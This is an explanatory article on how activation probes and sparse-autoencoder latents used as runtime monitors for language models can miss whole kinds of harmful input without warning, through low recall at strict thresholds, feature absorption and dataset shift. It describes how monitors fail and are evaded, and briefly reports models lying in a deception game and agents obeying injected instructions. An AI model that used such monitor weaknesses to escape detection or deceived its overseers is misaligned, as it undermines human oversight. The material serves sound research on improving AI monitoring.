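# Silent coverage gaps in monitors that read a language model's internal activations

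## How monitors read a model's activations, and how they can miss without a sign

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer such models to the public often run a runtime monitor beside them, which scores each request or answer while the model is in use and flags those above a threshold as harmful or deceptive. Some monitors use the text itself, while activation monitors use the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes the text. Activation monitors take very little computing power to run and do well on many tests. But one that does well overall can still have a silent coverage gap, which means that it misses nearly every input of one particular kind without any warning to the people who run it. They get no warning because the missed inputs receive low scores, as harmless inputs do.

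### Activations and probes

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for the token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are the model's activations. People don't normally look at them. Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as intermediate computations that are "used, then discarded".

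A probe is a small classifier that puts activations to a second use. The plainest kind, a linear probe, has one weight for each number in the vector. It multiplies every number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Suppose a vector had only three entries, (1.5, 0.5, −1), the probe's weights were 2, −1 and 0.5, and the constant was zero. The result would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. A real text has many tokens and therefore many vectors, and a common solution is to average over all of them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the procedure in a form that comes down to this:

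score = σ(average over tokens of w · x, plus b); flag the text if score > τ

Here x is the activation vector of one token, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and τ is the threshold. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

To find the weights, developers label texts as harmful or harmless, run the model on them, store the activations from one layer, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. This does not change the monitored model. A cruder method also works, as in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, where Llorente-Saguer (2026) subtracted the average activation of 100 harmless prompts from that of 100 harmful ones and used the direction of the difference as w.

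### Sparse autoencoders and latents

A probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few components drawn from a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe its two layers. An encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of numbers and sets all negative ones to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

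x ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the f values. The second penalty pushes most f values to exactly zero. The largest of these autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had about 34 million components, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

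One such component is a latent. Researchers work out what a latent represents by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, then name it. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and others for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. A developer could monitor a latent such as the one for dangerous content and flag any text on which it fires.

A latent named "deception" may respond to text about lying as well as to lying, and Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into its existence. Researchers check the name by asking whether the concept is present when the latent fires, but a monitor needs the latent to fire whenever the concept is present. It may not, for instance because of feature absorption, in which a more specific latent takes over part of the concept and the general one stays off.

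### Why developers want them

The main attraction of probes is that they add little computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that having a second language model read every conversation adds up to 100% if it is about as capable as the first. Smaller classifiers add less, but the amount is still significant. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that one mid-sized Claude model adds about 25% to the computation of the larger model it guards. For a probe they give 0.1%, an illustrative figure because the real architecture is confidential. A probe adds so little because the model already computes its activations to answer, leaving only a multiplication and a sum. Google has put probes into production in its Gemini models, and Anthropic uses a linear probe to screen all the traffic that its newer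 classifier system protects.

### Measuring a monitor

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is one minus recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Lowering the monitor's threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

Developers need a very low false positive rate because nearly all traffic is harmless. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day produces 10,000 false alarms daily. Checking a task repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if a monitor checks each harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false positive at each check, 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one alarm.

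Many papers summarise a monitor's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

By this measure the early evidence for probes was encouraging, and some of the best came from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, meaning those whose text indicates that significant harm could follow, such as a request for medical advice. The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the training set of about 8,000 texts in varied tones, lengths and languages.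 The researchers removed examples that word counts alone could classify, so that the probes could not rely on words such as "trivial". They then tested the probes on six datasets unlike the training data, among them clinical notes, mental-health discussions, tool-use scenarios and multilingual attempts to provoke harmful answers.

The mean AUROC across these datasets was above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models that read the text, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used raised the mean to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. The initial result is good evidence that the probe had learned more than a style of writing, since the test texts differ so much from the synthetic training texts. It is weaker evidence that the probe had learned the concept of high stakes, because GPT-4o labelled both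 sets and the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of it, though human annotators mostly agreed with the labels.

The same probes perform much worse at a strict threshold. With the false positive rate held at 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best text-reading model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither should be used alone where false alarms directly affect users, and recommended probes as a first filter, followed by a check that uses more compute.

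### Why a high AUROC can go with a low recall

Llorente-Saguer's mean-difference probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, has an AUROC of 0.975. At an FPR of 1% its recall is 0.654, so it misses about a third of the harmful prompts. The test set holds 670 harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones. An FPR of 1% therefore allows seven or eight false alarms, which puts the threshold near the eighth-highest harmless score. A harmful prompt that scores just below the threshold is missed, but it still outranks about 742 of the 750 harmless prompts, so it adds about 99% as much to the AUROC as a prompt that outranks them all. Recall at 1% FPR depends on the scores of a handful of unusually high-scoring harmless prompts, whereas the AUROC averages over about half a million pairs of prompts. This is also why the confidence interval for recall is wide, from 0.545 to 0.737.

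On this model, the highest harmless scores overlap with the harmful ones, and the threshold falls inside the overlap. When Llorente-Saguer fitted a better set of weights to the same activations, the AUROC rose by only 0.013, to 0.988, while recall at 1% FPR rose to 0.834. Large classifiers can show the same effect. ShieldGemma, a text-reading safety classifier with nine billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.939 on the same prompts and a recall of 0.304. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false positive rates, and use a version that gives those rates more weight.

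Gao reports a more extreme case from tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent meets hostile instructions planted in the results of its tools. One probe ranked the agent's individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once in ten attempts. The AUROC was measured over attempts and the recall over cases, and 38 cases fell just short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. Even so, a probe with a true recall much above 9% would be unlikely to miss all 38. The contrast was milder on data from McKenzie and colleagues, where an activation probe with an AUROC of 0.945 caught half the high-stakes inputs at a threshold set for the same false-alarm rate.

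### Subgroups and coverage

Anyone who measures recall at the deployed threshold will notice a poor overall figure. A good overall figure can still conceal a large failure, because harmful inputs are of many kinds. A subgroup is a part of the harmful cases that share a form, topic, length, source or kind of deception. If the subgroups do not overlap and together make up all the harmful cases, then

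overall recall = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₖrₖ

where p is a subgroup's share of the harmful cases and r is the recall within it. A rare subgroup has a small p, so its recall hardly affects the total. Take 1,000 harmful requests, of which 950 have an ordinary form and 50 a rare one, perhaps an unusual language or a request buried in computer code.

| Form of request | Requests | Recall | Flagged | Missed |
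|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 98% | 931 | 19 |
| Rare | 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 93.6% | 936 | 64 |

The overall recall is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936, or 93.6%. If the monitor had missed all 50 rare requests, overall recall would still be 93.1%. But the monitor would catch only about 10% of harmful requests from a user who always uses the rare form. The shares also come from the test set and can change in use. If half of all harmful traffic took the rare form, the same monitor at the same threshold would have an overall recall of 54%. If the testers had collected no rare requests, they would have reported 98%.

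Coverage is a monitor's recall at its deployed threshold, measured separately for each subgroup. In the example, coverage is 98% for one subgroup and 10% for the other, so a single number can't describe both.

Medical imaging researchers knew of this problem before anyone raised it for language models. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and only 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the network did worst on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk and who made up only a fifth of the positive test cases. The original labels did not separate the two groups, and the pattern was found only when a radiologist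 reviewed the network's errors. In a second example, a hip fracture detector had a recall of 98.1% overall but 90.0% on subtle fractures, which were 6% of the fractures and about a third of the misses. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to language models and adds that public leaderboards rarely report results by subgroup.

### What makes a gap silent

A coverage gap is silent when the missed cases get ordinary low scores and raise no warning. Gaps in activation monitors are normally silent because the monitor outputs only one number. A missed request for help with an attack may score 0.08, the same as a request for a soup recipe. A latent provides even less information. Almost every latent is zero on almost every token, so a zero on a deceptive passage is indistinguishable from any other zero.

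A linear probe returns a score for any vector, even one far from everything in its training data, and the score doesn't indicate that the input is unfamiliar. The three-weight probe above gave a score of 2 to the vector (1.5, 0.5, −1). It gives the same score to (51, 100, 0), since 102 − 100 = 2. The probe measures position along one direction and ignores all the others, so an input can be very unfamiliar in those other directions without affecting the score. Developers can add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, but the procedure that Kramár and colleagues describe applies the same weights and threshold to every new text, even one from a different distribution.

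Human review does not make up for this if reviewers see only flagged cases, because they can count the false alarms but not the misses. In medicine this is called verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that when only patients with a positive first test go on to the definitive test, sensitivity, the medical word for recall, comes out too high. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them; 75 of these have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among biopsied patients, the scan found 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. If the patients without a biopsy had the disease at the same rates as those with one, the scan's real recall would be about 57%.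 The bias is worse for a monitor whose unflagged traffic nobody samples, because it has no known misses, so calculating recall from the reviewed cases alone gives 100%.

Attackers can craft inputs to evade a probe, but the gaps described here can arise even when people write without knowing that a monitor exists. In hand-written tests by McKenzie and colleagues, a joking tone or a harmless opening sometimes lowered the probe's score for a high-stakes prompt. One such prompt asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then asked how to harass people in the street. The phrase "responsible money laundering" could also mislead the probe.

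## A sparse autoencoder latent that stops firing on part of its concept

Researchers who name a latent from the texts it fires on do not see the texts where it should have fired but didn't. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for such misses using the first letter of a word, a concept whose correct label is always clear. They found latents that fire on most words beginning with a given letter but not on a few, apparently arbitrary ones. They called this failure feature absorption.

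### "Starts with S" and the word "short"

The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its activations. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters ("tartan has the first letter: T") and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. The researchers trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at that new word, then looked for the latent whose direction best matched each probe.

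For the letter S, this was latent 6510 in one autoencoder at layer 3, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.) Anyone who read the words it fires on would conclude that it detects an initial S. But it does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires instead.

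To test whether latent 1085 also carries the first letter, the researchers set one latent at a time to zero (ablation) and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the wrong ones. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6 points, while no other latent had an effect of even 0.5. The drop could have been a side effect of deleting the word "short" from the activations, so the researchers removed from latent 1085 only the part of its direction that lies along the "starts with S" probe and repeated the ablation. The effect disappeared, which means that this part had caused it.

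The direction of latent 1085 is only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as that of latent 6510. But on "short", latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally would, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction. The model's activations still contain the full information that the word starts with S, even though latent 6510, the latent labeled for it, is off.

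Absorption is a harmful effect related to feature splitting, in which one general latent in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. At layer 0, for example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". A developer can find and monitor both. When a latent splits like this, adding the second latent typically raises F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent adds less than 0.01. With absorption, the general latent looks complete, and its label doesn't indicate that "short" is an exception.

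### Why training produces the gap

When one concept implies another, an autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty, here a penalty on the total size of its latent values, without reconstructing activations less accurately. For example, "short" always begins with S, so a latent for "short" can also supply the S direction, and the general latent for words that begin with S can stay off.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial activations made from four known features, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the other three in 5%. They trained an autoencoder with four latents, one for each feature. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four perfectly. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was also present, still in 5% of inputs. After training on these inputs, the latent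 for feature 0 fired when feature 0 occurred without feature 1, but not when both occurred. The latent for feature 1 added both directions to the reconstruction. Features 2 and 3 still occurred independently, and the autoencoder still recovered them perfectly.

The loss explains the result. We can see this by comparing the values of the latents for feature 0 (the parent) and feature 1 (the child) with and without absorption.

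| Input | Share of inputs | No absorption (parent latent, child latent) | Full absorption (parent latent, child latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Average total | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Reconstruction is exact in both cases, because under full absorption the child latent's direction is the sum of the two features. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by a sixth without adding reconstruction error.

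An appendix to the paper covers everything in between with a number δ, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When both features are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, and the child latent's direction is C + δP, where P is the parent feature and C the child. The reconstruction is then

(1 − δ)P + (C + δP) = P + C

which is correct for any δ. The average penalty is

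p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the share with the parent alone. It falls steadily as δ rises, provided that the two features ever occur together.

This derivation lets the child latent's direction grow longer when the parent's direction is added to it. Many autoencoders instead fix the length of every direction at 1, so the child latent must fire at √2 (about 1.41) to reconstruct both features. The average penalty is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27, which is still less than 0.30. The proof only compares solutions of one form and does not show that training will reach the one with the lowest penalty, though it did in the four-feature experiment.

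A monitor that reads the parent latent has the kind of gap described in the previous section. The latent's recall is 80% overall, but 100% when the child is absent and 0% when the child is present.

In real models, features vary in strength, and absorption is often partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary a little, the parent latent fired at 1.00 on the parent alone but at only 0.22 when the child was also present. With the child still present, it fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength dropped to 0.90, and to zero at 0.75. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss all three inputs that contain the child, although the latent is active on two of them. Absorption can also occur when the child doesn't always come with the parent. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent still fired more weakly on the two together, at 0.67.

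Designs that replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed budget of active latents have the same problem. When a latent absorbs its parent, it frees a place in the budget that the autoencoder can use to improve the reconstruction elsewhere. The same pattern appeared in a toy experiment with twelve features.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the reverse case, in which a shared direction for "fruit" replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. This merging loses detail, so the reconstruction gets worse. If k of the specific concepts are active and each has a distinctive part of size α, merging lowers the total loss only when the weight on the sparsity penalty exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With two active concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. In the example of Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, any sparsity penalty favours absorption because the reconstruction stays perfect.

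### How often it happens

To count cases in real autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues first identify the main latents for a letter, including any that result from splitting. They collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is zero, and estimate by ablation which latent matters most to the model's answer. A word counts as absorbed if that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0. Then

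absorption rate = absorbed words ÷ words that the probe classifies correctly

The researchers consider this an underestimate because it leaves out words on which a main latent fires weakly and words on which several latents share the absorbed direction. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so changing the activations at the original word has no effect. Even with this strict test, they found absorption in every one of the several hundred autoencoders they examined, including some of their own for small Llama and Qwen models.

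*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for autoencoders, extends the measure to every layer and to partial absorption. The new score doesn't use ablation. For each word, it separately adds up how much of the probe's direction the main latents supply (M) and how much the other latents supply (A). If the main latents supply less than the activation contains, the word scores A ÷ (A + M). The score is 0.25 when the main latents supply 3 units and the others 1, and it is 1 when the main latents are off. But the published settings count any latent with a positive contribution, however small and whether or not the model uses it.

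In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák argues that a measure of this kind finds absorption where there is none. He compared the two approaches on a new property, whether a word is capitalised. The projection measure found a single dominant substitute latent in 12% of 130 cases, against 3% for random directions. The ablation measure found none in 727 candidate words on Gemma-2-2B and none in 273 on the larger Gemma-2-9B, even though the larger model gave the right answer 91% of the time. He attributes this to the autoencoder spreading capitalisation over several latents, so that one may look dominant even though the model doesn't rely on it.

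The evidence for over-reporting is thin, as Dvořák acknowledges. It rests on one property and one family of autoencoders, and the confidence intervals for 12% and 3% slightly overlap. His projection measure also tests for one dominant latent, while the SAEBench score adds up the contributions of many, so the criticism applies to that score only indirectly. On the first-letter task, the absorption rate given by the ablation measure rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, so that measure can understate absorption where the model performs the task badly.

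Dvořák measured a mean rate of 3.2% on first letters at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The rate depended strongly on L0, the average number of latents active on a token. It was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445. Karvonen and colleagues report rates about three times as high for autoencoders of a similar design. The misses are concentrated in particular words, so a latent with a rate of 3% may fail on every occurrence of "short" and on hardly any occurrence of other words. The tests also count each word in the vocabulary once, however common it is. If the absorbed words are common, the share that a latent misses in ordinary text will be higher than the measured rate.

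Karvonen and colleagues compared autoencoders with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found that absorption worsened with width, the number of latents, in nearly every design. Developers have reasons to want both width and sparsity, since wider autoencoders reconstruct activations better and sparser ones are often easier to interpret. Chanin and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders tend to learn letter latents with high precision and low recall. Such a latent looks convincing to someone reading the examples on which it fires, but it makes a poor monitor. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 34 million latents, is some 500 times wider than the widest in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison. Absorption would be common in it if the trend continues that far, but the comparison did not test that autoencoder.

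Low recall can also occur without absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) confirms the effect of width and sparsity, but reports that in one common design with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of the words for a letter, and no other latent had absorbed the rest. Those autoencoders had not learned a latent for the letter, so a developer who measured only absorption would have found little wrong with them.

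### From spelling to deception and harmful requests

Suppose an autoencoder has a latent labelled "deception" and a more specific one for forged invoices. Forging an invoice is a form of deception, so by the loss argument, the specific latent can include the deception direction and the general one can stay off. A monitor on the general latent would then flag many kinds of lies but miss almost all forged invoices. Similarly, a latent for harmful requests might stay off on requests about one particular poison. This reduces the penalty in proportion to how often the specific concept occurs in the autoencoder's training data, so the harms a monitor is most likely to miss may be ones that are common in that data and have their own latents.

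This step from spelling to safety is an inference, because no published measurement of absorption appears to cover deception or harmful requests. The measurements cover first and last letters, capitalisation and, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), some families of concepts in the small model GPT-2. The inference has some support, because the derivation needs only a general concept, a specific one that implies it, and pressure towards sparsity. But "starts with S" is an exact property of a single token, while deception depends on context, extends over many tokens and may have no single direction in the activations. Ablation also found no absorption for capitalisation, so absorption may not affect every general concept.

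Many latents perform badly when tested directly as harm detectors. In *ActivationReasoning*, Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder with about 262,000 latents on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested it on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled for 14 kinds of harm. Their baseline was the single latent that fired most strongly on about 3,700 training examples. They compared it with the latent whose average value differed most between harmful and other texts, using a threshold tuned on the labels. They also tested a weighted sum of five latents and a small decision tree that can apply different thresholds to different latents. The table shows balanced accuracy for five of the categories, which is the average of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases left unflagged. Guessing gives 50%.

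| Category | Baseline latent | Chosen latent with tuned threshold | Five latents | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 57.4% | 91.3% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Privacy violation | 58.5% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| Terrorism | 52.2% | 52.2% | 72.4% | 86.0% |
| Violence | 51.5% | 55.6% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| Misinformation | 50.7% | 51.2% | 51.1% | 62.0% |
| Mean of all 14 | 57.9% | 73.4% | 79.2% | 83.0% |

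Balanced accuracy near 50% doesn't show whether a latent misses most cases or raises too many false alarms. A latent that caught 5% of terrorism cases and correctly ignored 99.4% of the rest would score 52.2%, but one that flagged almost everything could get the same score.

For child abuse, the baseline's low score came from a poor choice of latent or threshold, since a single latent can reach 91.3%. For terrorism, choosing and tuning a single latent brought no improvement, but the tree reached 86.0%, so the autoencoder holds the relevant information, spread over several latents. Absorption would produce this pattern, but so would a broad category, and this one includes organised crime. On misinformation, even the tree reached only 62.0%, which suggests that the autoencoder has no good latents for it. Helff and colleagues attribute the worst results to such missing latents and did not test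 for absorption.

A latent's label can also be wrong. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a game in which language models can win by lying about their faction. All 38 models tested lied. Latents that automatic labelling had linked to deception seldom fired during the lies, both in Gemma Scope and in autoencoders from the interpretability company Goodfire for Llama models. Turning these latents up or down did not stop the lying. Absorption could explain why they seldom fired, but it should leave the general latent firing on most other lies. It is at least as likely that the latents respond to text about deception and had little to do with the models' own lies.

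Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, may be another cause. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) looks for safety features that are active when a model refuses a harmful prompt and suppressed when a jailbreak succeeds. It takes these features from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce what one part of a layer computes. It tests whether a feature matters by switching it off and counting how many refusals turn into compliance. A monitor that reads such a feature would not fire when a jailbreak succeeds. A better autoencoder would not turn the feature back on, because the jailbreak has changed the model's processing.

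### Remedies and what they leave open

Monitoring several latents at once works well against splitting, where two or three latents together cover the concept. It is less effective against absorption, because each absorbing latent covers only a few inputs. Adding latent 1085, for example, restores coverage of "short" and its variants but of no other S words. Chanin and colleagues warn that a complete list may need far more latents than anyone would expect. Any absorbing latent left off the list leaves a gap, and finding that latent usually takes a labelled example of an input the monitor misses without it.

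A second approach changes how the autoencoder learns. Matryoshka autoencoders are trained to reconstruct each activation several times, first from a small group of latents and then from larger groups that include it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) explains why this helps general latents keep firing on specific cases. If the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is only in a later one, the first reconstruction can't use the "short" latent, so the "starts with S" latent must fire on the word "short" as well.

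In the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption at the usual levels of sparsity, and it worsened only slightly as they grew. However, their reconstruction was somewhat poorer, and at an L0 above 200 they were often no better than other designs. Absorption can also still occur between two latents in the same group, where the original loss argument still holds. Martin-Linares and Ling note that latents within a group can also remain redundant or mix several concepts. Other new designs include the subspace-aware autoencoders and *Tree SAE* (2026), which explicitly learns hierarchies of features. Their designers also test for absorption on first letters, so a good score is only weak evidence that these designs would reduce absorption for a concept like deception.

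An ordinary linear probe avoids absorption. In the four-feature example, a probe whose weights point along the parent feature gives 1 whether the parent appears alone or with the child, while the absorbed latent gives 1 for the parent alone and 0 for the two together. Both read the same activation, and absorption affects only how the autoencoder divides it up. Chanin and colleagues found that no latent matched the probes at identifying first letters. A developer who has labels can replace the latent with a probe to avoid the gap created by the autoencoder's training, but the probe can fail on kinds of harm that its labelled examples leave out.

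Latents can still make good inputs to a probe. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, using a version of GPT-4o and an autoencoder with about 512,000 latents. For each text, they took each latent's highest value on any token. They then kept the 1,000 latents that best separated the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. Such a classifier can give weight to both a general latent and the specific latents that absorb it, if the training texts include cases where the specific latents fire.

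The method generally beat probes on raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. For harassment, ten latents were nearly enough when training data was plentiful. Taking the highest value over all tokens was essential to the method's performance but made raw-activation probes worse. If a developer can use more computation per text, Tillman and Mossing recommend instead adding a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and probing the activations that follow. They also mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, did as well as their best methods or slightly better.

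These results make a good case for using many latents with labels, but not for relying on a single latent with a convincing name. They are AUROCs over whole test sets, with no recall at a fixed threshold and no breakdown by kind of harassment or violence, so they could miss a gap of the "short" type. The latent-based probes also generalised worse than probes on raw activations in two of four tests on a different kind of text from the training data, such as other languages after training on English.

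## Malicious-prompt probes tested on datasets they never saw

Developers usually train a probe on labelled examples from public datasets. The probe may then do well on prompts from those datasets but badly on harmful prompts from elsewhere. Fomin (2026) measured this difference in *When Benchmarks Lie* by testing probes on entire datasets excluded from their training data.

### Withholding a whole dataset

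Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email, document or tool result that an AI agent reads. The harmless prompts include everyday instructions and staff emails from the energy company Enron. The main probe is a logistic regression, a common type of linear probe. It reads layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message.

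Researchers normally test such a probe by cross-validation. They mix all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested on each part. The training data then includes similar prompts from the same dataset as each test prompt. Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this overlap by training on every dataset except one, testing on that one, and repeating this for each dataset. Fomin merged one tiny dataset into a similar one for this test, which left 17 datasets.

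The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on withheld datasets. This means it ranked 0.4% of harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order in cross-validation and 8.8% on withheld datasets. Testing on the official test files that come with six of the datasets did not reveal the problem either, since the AUROC there was 0.997. The drop in AUROC on withheld datasets was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 8.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

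The losses are very uneven. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, so the share a probe flags is its recall. The table gives recall for Llama-3.1-8B at a threshold of 0.5, with each dataset withheld from training in turn. The last column is for a probe trained on SAE latents.

| Withheld dataset | Content | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in tool results | 98.9% | 100.0% |
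| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% | 65.2% |
| LLMail | Instructions planted in emails | 71.4% | 58.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% | 41.9% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% | 36.2% |

When the training data included Mosscap, the probe caught 99.5% of the prompts in Mosscap's official test file. Withholding the dataset raised the miss rate from about one in 200 to one in five.

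A good result on one model is also weak evidence that a probe will work on another. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught nearly all of InjecAgent, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it, despite an AUROC of 0.998 in cross-validation. Changing where the probe reads activations improves recall on some datasets and reduces it on others. When Fomin moved the reading point from the end of the user's message to the end of the formatted prompt, recall rose from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on LLMail.

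These figures come from a low threshold, at which the probe flagged 6.8% of all harmless prompts and 17.4% of the Enron emails. At a higher threshold, which flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, it caught 45.8% of harmful requests, 20.4% of jailbreaks and 11.5% of password attacks.

Even leave-one-dataset-out testing can overestimate how well a probe handles new datasets, because a similar dataset may remain in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, and when Fomin withheld both at once, combined recall on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

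Probes on latents did worse overall than probes on raw activations on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.838 against 0.912. But on Gemma-3-27B the latent-based probe was more accurate on withheld datasets, at 76.2% against 68.3%.

### How a probe can learn the source of a prompt

Five other datasets contain only harmless prompts, so for these and the six all-malicious ones, a probe that recognises the dataset can label the prompt correctly. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using SAE latents and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A probe can therefore get a near-perfect score in cross-validation partly by learning that text laid out like Enron's is harmless and text laid out like Mosscap's is malicious, but these rules don't help on a new source.

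Single-label datasets explain only part of the gap between cross-validation and testing on withheld datasets. On five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, the gap still averaged 12.5 points. Such datasets can have their own regularities, for instance if one author wrote all the attacks in a similar style.

To find latents that depend on particular datasets, Fomin trained the latent-based probe on everything, then trained it again with each dataset withheld, and compared the weights. The retention of latent j is

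rⱼ = the lowest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ ÷ wⱼ over all datasets i

where wⱼ is the latent's weight in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is withheld. A retention near 1 means that the latent keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing.

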